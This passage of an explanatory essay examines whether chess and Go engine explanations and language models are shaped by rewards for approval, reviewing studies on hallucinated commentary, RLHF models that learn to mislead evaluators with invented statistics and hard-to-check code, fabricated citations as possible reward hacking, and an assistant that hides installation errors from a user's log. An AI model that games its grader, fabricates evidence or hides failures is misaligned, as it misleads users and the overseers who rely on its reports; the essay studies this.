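Both players did better with any description of the move tree than with no help. But o3, the better player, did worse with seven of the eight kinds of description than with the raw tree, and equally well with the eighth. The weaker player did slightly better with four of the eight than with the tree. Cui and colleagues describe putting strategies into words as beneficial but lossy. When they widened one puzzle's tree from 3 moves to 11, the description only about doubled in length, and for longer puzzles the writer sometimes left out whole branches.

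Concept names such as "fork" or "king safety" did not help o3 and helped the weaker reader only somewhat, because they don't tell a player what to do next. When the writer had only these names to work from, it had to fill in the moves itself, and the result could be worse than no explanation. When o3 read text that gpt-oss-120b had written this way, its score fell from 62.2% to 51.9%, and to 42.1% after revision. In one puzzle, both writers, working from the names alone, recommended a capture with the queen when the only legal capture was by the king.

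Human concepts may also fit poorly with how strong programs represent a position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

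Revision improved o3's descriptions but made gpt-oss-120b's worse. In each case, a second copy of the same model criticized the text, and the first copy rewrote it up to three times. In one example, gpt-oss-120b had correctly written that Black comes out ahead in every line. After three rounds, its text was much longer and described Black's position as "already lost", even though the model had been given Stockfish's moves throughout.

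The team also tested 30 university students on 30 puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's own solution and ten with o3's description of the engine's moves. Against the opponent's most awkward reply, students averaged 43.7% without help, 53.1% with the book and 51.3% with o3. Perfect play would have scored 72.2%, so either text gave students roughly a third of the possible improvement. When the opponent played the expected moves, students averaged 60.4% with o3's text and 57.3% with the book's. These gaps are small and scores varied a lot between students, but the pattern fits the team's interpretation that o3 described the main line well and the side lines less well.

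The book's explanation for one of these puzzles was a single sentence: a temporary queen sacrifice wins a piece because a knight fork then wins the queen back. The text from o3 was longer and recommended the same move, but described it as taking a pawn when the piece on that square was a knight.

### How much of the commentary is true

Mistakes like that one are common. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to write commentary on 325 position-move pairs, explaining each move as a chess instructor would to a club player. They split each commentary into small factual claims. A judge, GPT-5.4 equipped with Stockfish and other chess tools, then checked every claim that tools could check, such as "The queen on e4 attacks the bishop on b4".

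Without access to chess tools, the models got between 10.0% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 55.5% (Qwen3-8B, a small open model) of these claims wrong. GPT-5.4 got 22.0% wrong. Four of the models were also tested with chess tools, and their error rates fell to between 6.7% and 14.6%. Gemini had the lowest rate, but this slightly overstates its accuracy, because it used up its allowance of tool calls and wrote nothing on about 30% of the positions. Newer models may well do better.

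The commentaries also left out many of the ideas that expert annotators had thought worth mentioning. On the 125 positions for which the team had lists of these ideas, the best model covered 58.3% of them. Tools raised coverage for some models but not for GPT-5.4, which covered about 44% with or without them. Other models often mentioned ideas that one model missed, so choosing the best commentary on each position would have covered 83.1%.

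Probably nobody gained from these falsehoods. Access to tools let the models look up facts without changing their training, and it cut errors by between a third and three-fifths. If training had made the models favour these particular falsehoods, looking up the facts should have helped less. The kinds of error also suggest that nobody gained. Weaker models put pieces on the wrong squares, and stronger ones got the position wrong several moves into a variation. With tools, most of the remaining errors concerned tactics, such as a defence missing from the commentary, which are harder for a club player to notice than a misplaced bishop.

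The true error rates could be higher. Four good amateur players reviewed 50 of the claims, and each agreed with 83–94% of the judge's "false" verdicts but only 14–57% of its "true" verdicts. The latter range comes from a sample of 15 claims, and counts a player's answer of "mostly correct" as disagreement. Hebbar and colleagues also found that the judge rejected some valid claims, so they treat their rates as estimates.

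### Reasons that fit only one board

A true statement about a position can still explain nothing, and Press and Golubev (2026) tested for this in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They took 100 master-game positions in which one move kept a modest advantage and another lost it, then had Stockfish play on after each move. They showed a language model four boards that followed the good move and four that followed the bad one. The model had to state the difference as a *motif*, a feature that is either present or absent, written as a short computer program.

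The researchers then tested each motif on 24 boards the model hadn't seen. Eight came after the good move, eight came after the bad move, and eight came after the player had made the good move but lost the advantage through a later mistake. Each motif's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" distinguished the boards after the good move from those after the bad move, but the pawn was still there after the later mistake, so it could not have been the reason for the advantage.

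When the researchers simply asked for an explanation, the average scores of eight language models ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models in the test, scored lowest. One of its motifs checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5.

The comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages themselves. A program that answered at random on every board would average about 35%, higher than any model scored, but this doesn't mean the models are worse than chance. Real motifs tend to hold or fail across a whole group of similar boards, and failing one group completely brings the score to zero.

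Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the model propose general motifs and tests each on 200,000 positions. It keeps a motif if it is more common in winning positions than in losing ones and doesn't largely repeat one already kept. For example, "ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a move, the method picks the motifs that best fit the case, and a language model puts them into words. In chess, BinProp raised the scores of all eight models, to between 17.4% and 29.6%. It also raised all eight models' scores in Go, where the best four reached 30–31%. Asking directly had produced Go motifs about three stones on fixed points, while BinProp found features such as how many stones each side has in groups close to capture.

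Sets of motifs with higher scores also agreed more often with Stockfish about which line was better, so the score seems to reflect chess knowledge. But Press and Golubev don't claim that their motifs reproduce Stockfish's reasoning, so even a good motif may be unfaithful in the sense defined earlier.

### Judging the text or the reader's play

If a judge scores explanations by how good they sound and can't check a claim, the claim gets the same score whether it is true or false. Hebbar and colleagues showed how serious this problem can be in GCC-Eval, an earlier method in which a language model with access to engine analysis rates chess commentary. It gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims were wrong. Of the commentaries GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, 96.9% got a high mark for relevance. The share was the same among those in which at least half of the checkable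 claims were false. GCC-Eval scores distinguished fluent models from clumsy ones, but not a model's true commentary from its false commentary.

Expert readers do better than this, though perhaps less than one would hope. Press and Golubev asked 15 titled players to choose between BinProp's explanation and the ordinary one from the same model. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, which barely includes an even split. On the test with unseen boards, BinProp's average score was nearly three times that of the ordinary explanations. Two players who saw the same question agreed only 63% of the time. Their preference for BinProp was stronger on questions where they mostly agreed, which suggests that expert approval reflects quality to some extent but is quite noisy.

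Scoring an explanation by the reader's later play relies on Stockfish's evaluation of the position the reader reaches, which the writer's style can't influence. The score is the difference between the reader's result with the explanation and the same reader's result without it. Fluent but wrong advice therefore lowers the score, as it did when o3 played worse with gpt-oss-120b's concept-based text than with no explanation. Omissions also show up in the score, provided the opponent is allowed to leave the main line. An explainer trained on such a score would be cooperative.

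The measure also has weaknesses. A student who was falsely told that the queen was taking a pawn, and played the move anyway, got full marks. The final position doesn't reveal that error, so catching it requires checking each claim. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, the text also stayed available throughout the puzzle, so a reader could succeed by following instructions without learning anything. The raw move tree did very well under these conditions, even though it contains no reasons. The grandmasters faced a harder test because they had to solve new puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

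Results also depend on who is reading. The book's solutions helped the students slightly more than o3's descriptions did when the opponent chose awkward replies, but o3 itself did better with its own descriptions (61.9%) than with the book's solutions (58.8%). A developer who used a language model in place of human readers would have picked the text that helped the students slightly less.

And the measure needs a referee like Stockfish, which most plans don't have.

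## Where the wish to please enters game explanation

Human approval plays no part in training a chess engine, but it could still affect how the engine's moves are explained. Developers often train the language models that present these moves partly on human preferences, and chess sites have customers to keep.

### How QUEEN learned to explain its moves

Bhaskar and colleagues call their combination of Leela's network and a small language model QUEEN. It makes a good test case because they published their filters and prompts. They trained it in stages:

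1. They froze both networks and trained only the connection between them, using questions such as which pieces can give check. A program supplied the answers.
2. The small language model learned to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations. Of the original 15,000, the team kept the 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and, according to Stockfish, cost at most 10 percentage points of winning chances.
3. In a new position, the model proposed three moves and analysed the position after each. If one of those analyses recommended a mistake, the procedure started again from that position.
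4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position.
5. The team compared the main line in the merged explanation with the one the model had first given. They looked at the first move where the lines differed, and if Stockfish rated the new move worse, they threw the merged explanation out. The model then trained on the rest.

They ran the last three stages seven times, usually with around 250,000 explanations per round. QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's on Lichess.

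Judgments of style don't affect QUEEN's training. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations for coherence and fluency only after training, to compare QUEEN with other models. The filters don't depend on what readers believe, so this training doesn't reward QUEEN for misleading them.

Human approval could still have influenced QUEEN through imitation. If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned from human ratings to sound surer than it should, QUEEN would have learned to sound that way too. The instructions to Qwen counter this to some extent by telling it to be "a faithful editor and synthesizer, not an independent chess analyst", and to recommend the move with the best evaluation even if the prose favours another. But they also tell it to keep the established style.

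The team also built a version without GPT-5.6 Sol. A program filled in templates from Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation, producing stiff sentences that began "Consider black knight on g8 advances to f6". This version was the stronger player at all four stages they compared, so QUEEN didn't need GPT-5.6 Sol for its playing strength. Yet after further rounds it was using common phrases from chess writing, such as "a comfortable game" and "sufficient compensation". That style probably came from Qwen or the small language model, the two general-purpose language models still in the process.

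None of this shows that QUEEN flatters anyone. In the team's own sample explanation, it says a black knight on f8 is "still on its starting square", although no knight starts there. That mistake benefits nobody, and it could go uncaught because Stockfish checked the moves but nothing checked the description.

The grades show what could happen if a developer trained on style. C1-4B, an earlier chess language model, lost all 32 of its test games.

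| Model | Estimated rating | Soundness of concepts (out of 5) | Fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| C1-4B | 514 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

A reward for fluency would favour C1-4B over QUEEN. The score for concepts looks more useful, but GPT-5.6 Sol judged it and gave itself the highest mark. That mark may be accurate, or the model may be biased towards its own way of writing.

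### A Go model with no reward for its prose

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained a language model called LoGos to play Go and explain its reasoning in words. They started with models not yet tuned to follow instructions and trained them on KataGo's analysis of 10 million positions, 100,000 comments from human game analyses, and worked reasoning from other fields such as maths and programming. They then used reinforcement learning, in which LoGos reasoned about a position, chose a move and estimated the chance of winning.

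The reward depended on where KataGo ranked the move:

| Move chosen | Reward |
|---|---|
| KataGo's first choice | 1 − 0.1e |
| Second or third choice | 0.8 − 0.1e − 0.2d |
| Fourth to tenth choice | 0.6 − 0.1e − 0.2d |
| Any other move, in the right format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Here e grows with the error in LoGos's estimate, and d grows with the gap between the chosen move and the best one. Both have the form 10x / (1 + 10x), where x is the error or the gap as a fraction. If LoGos picks the best move and its estimate is off by 5 percentage points, e is 0.33 and the reward is about 0.97. With the same error, the reward for a second choice that is 2 percentage points worse than the best move is about 0.73.

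Training therefore gave LoGos more reward for an accurate number, whether or not a reader would follow or believe its reasoning. The reasoning could increase the reward only indirectly, by leading to a better move.

Ma and colleagues explain that they did not reward correct use of Go terms because no language model was good enough at Go terminology to judge it. They don't mention any worry about rewarding persuasive prose, so a team with a better judge might well add a reward for using the terms correctly.

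Amateur Go players later rated 226 of LoGos's answers. The move was right in 218 of them, but the players marked only 121 of those 218 explanations as correct, with 37 incorrect and 60 ambiguous. In one answer, LoGos called D17 a "star point", but the star point is the adjacent D16. In an answer marked ambiguous, it said a move would establish "a solid base", which is hard to call false and doesn't tell the player much.

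LoGos was not rewarded for approval, yet it wrote vague, agreeable prose like this, which one might blame on such a reward. It also wrote stage directions, including "(Taking up a fan and gently waving it)". Some of this may come from the human commentary or from the reasoning examples, which other language models had written. Whatever the source, a pleasing style is weak evidence that a model was trained for approval.

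### Kinder labels for weaker players

Chess sites are more open about wanting players to feel good. Chess.com, a large commercial site, labels each move in its Game Review by how much it reduces the player's expected score. According to the help page *How are moves classified?*, a loss of 0.05 to 0.10 points is an inaccuracy, a loss of up to 0.20 is a mistake, and a larger loss is a blunder. The expected score depends on the player's rating as well as the engine's evaluation, so the same move can get different labels for players with different ratings.

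That adjustment is defensible, because a beginner who loses a pawn to another beginner still has a decent chance of winning, while a grandmaster facing another grandmaster may not. The site's second adjustment is harder to justify as measurement, because it relaxes the definition itself. A "brilliant" move is a good piece sacrifice, and according to the page, Chess.com is "more generous in defining a piece sacrifice for newer players". It is also more generous to new players with the label "great".

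In the forum thread *estimated rating bug or by design*, one user tested how players' ratings affect the game review. They uploaded a 1985 world championship game between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, then changed the players' listed ratings to about 500 and ran the review again. Karpov's total of inaccuracies, mistakes and missed opportunities fell from eight to five. His accuracy score didn't change, and he still had no brilliant or great moves. This is only one game, but the result is consistent with the help page.

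Chess.com also estimates the rating at which someone played a game. In the forum thread *How does chess.com calculate your rating in game review?*, started by FabiSmurf, a user replied that the estimate depends on accuracy and "somewhat" on both players' actual ratings. In *Report Card in Game Review*, drittman13 announced that the site grades the opening, middlegame and endgame by comparing players with others of the same rating, and asked users whether the grading felt "too harsh or too lenient". If developers act on the answers, users' approval affects the grades much as raters' approval affects a reward model, though more slowly.

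Accuracy scores have already changed for a similar reason. According to *How is accuracy in Analysis determined?*, the old scale gave single-digit scores to players who had found perhaps 40% of the best moves, which "made some people feel bad", while near-perfect scores led to accusations of cheating. The new scale puts most games between 50 and 95 so that scores feel like school test grades. Lichess warns its users against that comparison, since hard positions lower the score and easy ones raise it. Lichess's published formulas don't include the player's rating, although it also tuned game accuracy to players' expectations.

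There is no such evidence for coaching text. Chess.com's guide *Game Review* describes a virtual coach that goes through the key moments of a game, but doesn't mention gentler wording for weaker players. The best-documented change to the coach was meant to please users by giving them more information. *Game Review's Coach Now With More In-Depth Line Explanation* reports that the site replaced its "Retry" button with one that explains each move in a line, because users had asked for deeper explanations.

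Chess.com has a commercial reason to make reviews enjoyable, because its paid memberships include unlimited reviews. Its announcement *Game Review And Analysis Now Even More Fun And Helpful* describes "hoping to see a brilliant move" as part of the experience. If players who overrate their sacrifices are more likely to subscribe, the company has an incentive to mislead them. But the help pages don't give this as the reason for the generous labels, and encouraging beginners is also a good reason. The site also publishes the rule for the labels, though beginners probably haven't read it.

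### When a player dislikes the commentary

Magnus Carlsen's company Take Take Take uses player feedback to improve its chess coach. *Building a Chess Coach* (Dole and Steinskog, 2026) describes how the coach works. Stockfish finds the best moves, other programs detect tactics and weaknesses, and Maia estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to find each move. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then puts these findings into English. It is not supposed to add its own analysis, but it still makes some things up.

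When a player marks a comment as bad, an AI programming assistant investigates. It can change the instructions to the language model or the programs that detect tactics, and a person reviews any change before it is applied. During a live demonstration, one of the presenters marked a comment as bad without checking whether it was. The assistant asked, "What specifically feels wrong about the commentary?" and he admitted that nothing was wrong with it.

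A complaint starts an inquiry but doesn't count as proof of a mistake, so using complaints this way is much safer than using ratings as a reward. Still, players complain about comments they dislike, so a false comment that praises their play will probably go unreported. The company also tests the coach on 16 scenarios from real games, which could catch some of the errors that players enjoy.

### Contempt and queen odds

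Some engines take their opponent into account. Stockfish used to have a setting called contempt, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* defines as a program's estimated superiority over its opponent. A program with high contempt avoids early draws against weaker players. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (2018), the developers set the default to 20 centipawns in January 2018 so that Stockfish would keep the tension longer when slightly behind. According to *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847* (2018), from the same site, they raised it from 21 to 24 that November, partly "to top the rating lists". Those lists rank engines, so the aim was to beat weaker programs rather than people in particular.

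The setting did reach readers, by accident. In the forum thread *To analysis.sesse.net owner : disable contempt*, someone running a Stockfish analysis explained that contempt had become the default for analysis as well as play. It added 0.21 pawns for whichever side was to move, so in a level position White's evaluation would swing between +0.21 and −0.21 from one move to the next. The distortion annoyed readers and had nothing to do with winning their approval. The developers removed the setting in 2021 because they could not get it to work with the neural network, according to their note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (2021).

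Leela's queen-odds versions depend much more on human weakness. They start without a queen, which is hopeless against perfect play, so they can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. A good odds engine needs to avoid simple exchanges and set problems that people tend to get wrong. Like the poker engine, it gains by misleading its opponent but not by misleading someone who studies the game later. Its moves would still be poor general advice, since a trap that beats a hurried club player may lose against a strong one.

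### Lines from an engine and lines from a language model

The premise that game explanations are free of approval incentives holds for Stockfish's own evaluation and principal variation. Readers' opinions don't affect either, and contempt, the one setting that distorted the numbers, has been removed. The premise doesn't hold in general for labels, and it is uncertain for prose, because approval may have shaped the language model before it was used to explain chess.

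A principal variation in a written explanation may not come from an engine. QUEEN writes its own, and Bhaskar and colleagues found at least one mistake in about a third of them, even though the first move was sound in 92% of puzzles and 97% of ordinary positions. QUEEN also chose a different move from Leela in 538 of 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, so its commentary can't be read as an account of why Leela plays a move. A player can check QUEEN's line with Stockfish in a few seconds, but checking the reason QUEEN gives for it takes much more work.

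## How rewarding approval changes answers and plans

Explanations of chess and Go engines give only indirect evidence about the effects of rewarding approval. Researchers can get direct evidence by comparing the same language model before and after it is rewarded for convincing people.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closest to a controlled comparison. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models by telling them to deceive or by using rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary approval training would have the same effect when nobody intended it. This was the first systematic test with human readers, but later work has put part of the result in doubt.

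### Training two small models for approval

The experiment used two models of about 7 billion parameters each. The reading model got a question about a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The programming model wrote solutions to competition-style problems. Both tasks have a known right answer. People working without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

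For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model on. People in a pilot study ran about 2.4 simple tests on each program they checked, so the team instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

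Then human evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. On the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
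|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but correctness hardly improved. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain why the rate rose.

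The evaluators were still trying. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading set-ups and for nine of the ten programmers, although the statistical evidence for the programmers' increase is borderline (p = 0.049) because there were so few of them.

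### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before approval training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, the arguments defended one answer throughout and supported it with better-chosen evidence, some of it invented. On a question about making academic journals free to read, the trained model made up economic statistics to support the wrong answer. The evaluator agreed with it, noting that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

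After training, wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. This made them hard to read, so evaluators relied on running tests instead. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator thought of, while the original model's program failed the first one. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. As described earlier, approval training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the others.

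All of this could happen without the model intending anything. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model. Perhaps nothing inside the model marked these outputs as deceptive, or perhaps the detector didn't transfer between models.

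### The same models rewarded only for being right

An appendix to the paper has the most useful result for a comparison with game engines. Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models again, this time rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

The starting model, tasks and training method were the same as before, but the reward no longer depended on how the output looked to a reader. Chess and Go engines are trained under roughly the same condition. In the language model, correctness rose, approval rose only a little or even fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than after approval training.

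The reading model's arguments were also unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they weren't sure. This makes sense because the reward depended only on the choice of answer, not on the argument. Readers got more reliable answers with less helpful explanations, much as chess players do with Stockfish. In the programming experiment, the reward covered the whole output, and evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. A plan resembles both tasks, since a developer can sometimes test its steps but can rarely test the argument for them.

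The comparison with an engine is imperfect because AlphaZero started from random play, while these models had first learned to imitate human arguments and programs and could have picked up persuasive habits from that training. The appendix covers fewer questions than the main study and reports results only for small models. It also depends on an answer key, which developers of planners usually don't have.

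### Doubts about the reading experiments

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up criticising it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They re-ran the reading experiment with the ChatbotArena reward and found that the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The reason was in the code, which cut each passage to about 480 tokens (word fragments), though the average passage has about 5,000. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the critics used as a checker, judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left. The reward models never saw the passage, so the reward could not measure whether an answer was right. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to be right and could learn little except how to sound right.

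The critics then repeated the training with a newer model. They gave the model and the reward model the full passage, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as it had in the original set-up. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from the older model or the answer format.

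Chandna and his co-authors didn't repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing than before on the 28% it gets wrong, and nobody has checked. They also fixed only one of the three set-ups. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

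The forum version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that popular training software often cuts long texts, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long source. Many reviewers are in that position. But according to the critics, the original paper mentioned neither choice, and it presented its training as standard practice.

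The evaluators were real people, and the trained models did fool them more often. The critique undermines the inference from that result to ordinary RLHF. Both sets of results fit a narrower reading. When neither the model nor its judge can find the truth, approval training makes the model more persuasive but not more accurate, though it can improve accuracy when both can. Training a planner for approval may be worse than either case, because the planner often has information that its judge lacks.

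Chandna and colleagues agree that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. They consider this clear in theory and say the effect has already appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They question how strong it is when developers train on ratings from paid annotators. A planner trained on its own customers' approvals would be closer to the commercial systems, where they accept that the effect occurs.

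### Sources that nobody checks

The references that language models invent might be another sign that rewarding approval changes answers. A source makes an answer or a plan look better supported, and most readers don't look it up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training, 900 questions about case law, science and medicine.

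The fabrication rate was 4.8% for models with only their initial training on text and 56.7% for models also trained to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models with this further training. In the original set of models, it did not do so in those with only initial training. Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that checked surface features of the citations but not whether the sources existed. It rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time because they cited more.

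This is what we would expect if training had rewarded answers for looking scholarly. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. A model trained to follow instructions might also invent a source simply because the user asked for one. Naboulsi concludes that this is "possibly, but not proven" a case of exploiting the reward. To settle this, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed too.

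### What plans add

Answers to reading questions are a fairly easy case for approval training, because someone can check whether they are right. A plan to move a company's records to a new system might win approval and go wrong months later, after the approval has already entered the training data. Even then, nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have gone. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned from each game only after the result was known.

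Plans also have drawbacks that the reviewer never sees. A migration might use up the goodwill of the staff who have to work the weekend, or leave an old password in place. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole position. A reader may not understand the engine's analysis, but the engine has no extra information about where the pieces are.

A planner can draft far more plans than anyone will read. If it shows people only the highest-rated draft, that draft's rating will overstate its quality on average, even if every reviewer is honest and no draft was written to deceive.

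### The best-rated of 100 plans

Suppose a planner drafts 100 plans, and a reviewer, or a reward model trained to predict the reviewer, rates all of them. Each rating is

rating = true value + error

Suppose the true values and the errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan's rating will average about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5.

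True value and error contribute equally to the spread of ratings, so on average they contribute equally to a high rating. About half of the winner's apparent advantage of 3.5 is real (roughly 1.8), and the rest is error.

| Plans drafted | Winner's rating | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

So the winner is better than an average plan, and drafting more plans improves it further, but the reviewer's overestimate grows just as fast. A perfect judge would have picked a plan worth 2.5 from the same 100. If the errors vary twice as much as the true values, the winner's rating rises to 5.6 while its true value falls to 1.1.

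If errors vary as much as true values, two reviewers with independent errors would prefer the same plan in 67% of pairs. In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people compared chatbot replies from a well-known training set and agreed with its existing labels only 56% of the time. The titled chess players who compared explanations agreed with each other 63% of the time. Both rates are below 67%, so the assumption, if anything, understates reviewers' errors, though plans that differ a lot would be easier to compare than two similar replies.

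Wu also tested how firmly people held these preferences. Each participant picked the better of two replies and then explained the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised the reply they had rejected.

In another experiment, Wu trained reward models on preference data after swapping some of the labels at random, and used each model to pick the best of up to 64 replies. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about which reply was better. The resulting picks scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. Yet the faulty model's own scores kept rising as the number of replies grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The faulty model also favoured longer replies. Wang and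 colleagues call traits like length and a deferential tone "survivor features" because they remain after training reduces a complicated judgement to a single score.

Stockfish has a version of this problem too. It plays the move with the highest evaluation, so on average it somewhat overrates the move it chooses. But a player who checks the move makes different errors from the engine's, and may spot a problem that its search missed. Choosing plans by a reviewer's ratings tends to select plans whose faults that same reviewer overlooks. If the reviewer looks again and makes the same errors, the rating is still 3.5. A second reviewer with independent errors would rate the same plan at about 1.8, and one whose errors had a 0.5 correlation with the first reviewer's would rate it at about 2.7.

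The covariance theorem implies that training on ratings has much the same effect as choosing among drafts, but training makes the selection part of how the planner writes every plan.

### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

The errors in the example of the 100 plans were random. A planner that carries out part of its work before reporting back can also affect what its reviewer sees. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards in that situation.

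In one example, an AI assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

A made-up example shows how training for approval can reward hiding errors. Suppose a failed installation leaves the user 10 points worse off if the error is visible and 12 if it is hidden, because a hidden fault is harder to fix. Not attempting the installation scores 0. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and otherwise assumes no attempt was made, so they score it 0.25 × −12, or −3. They score a visible failure −10. Training then favours hiding the error, even though hiding it leaves the user 2 points worse off. Hiding would lose its advantage only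 if the user were at least 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

Given what the user believes about empty logs, −3 is the right score. That belief may have been accurate when training started, but training changes how often the assistant hides its failures.

Readers can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the user suspects the assistant skipped it. RLHF can then teach the assistant to print a long record of everything it does, although the user would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A planner with the same habit would fill its plans with steps that make it look diligent but make the work worse.

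They call hiding of the first sort *deceptive inflation* and the costly display *overjustification*, and they prove that RLHF produces at least one of them whenever partial information leads it astray. The argument is short. Let J be the average true value of what the AI does, and let J_obs be the average value that the reviewer infers from what they see. Given enough comparisons, RLHF pushes up J_obs. Whenever the two differ, the reviewer is either overestimating or underestimating, so

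J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate

Now compare the behaviour that is best for J_obs with the behaviour that is best for J, and suppose that neither is best on the other measure. The behaviour RLHF prefers has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too. Either the reviewer overestimates more, which is deceptive inflation, or the reviewer underestimates less while the real result gets worse, which is overjustification. (The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the reviewer.)

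Lang and colleagues checked the examples in small simulations, varying how suspicious the user was and the size of the penalty for hidden errors or long logs. The assistant switched behaviour where the theory predicted in every case of the hidden-error example and all but four of the long-log example. These toy problems with simulated users confirm the mathematics but don't measure how often real systems behave this way.

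In the theory, a reviewer who knew exactly how the AI behaves, and reasoned perfectly from that, would judge it correctly on average however little they saw. No real reviewer is in that position. The theory also assumes that the AI can affect what people see only through its actions, so it leaves out cases where the AI tells them how things went. Lang and colleagues mention the example of an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the money is growing when it isn't. This omission matters a great deal for planners, because a planner can influence reviewers directly through its account of its own plan.

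### Models that follow the grader

In the cases so far, a model could mislead its readers without representing them at all, as a stick insect fools a bird. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (whatever scores its output) wants. They call this *reward-seeking*.

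A model that follows the grader is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, the model acts exactly like one that follows the developers. Asking the model, or stating the grader's preference in the prompt, doesn't work well either, because the model may detect the test and do what it predicts the testers want.

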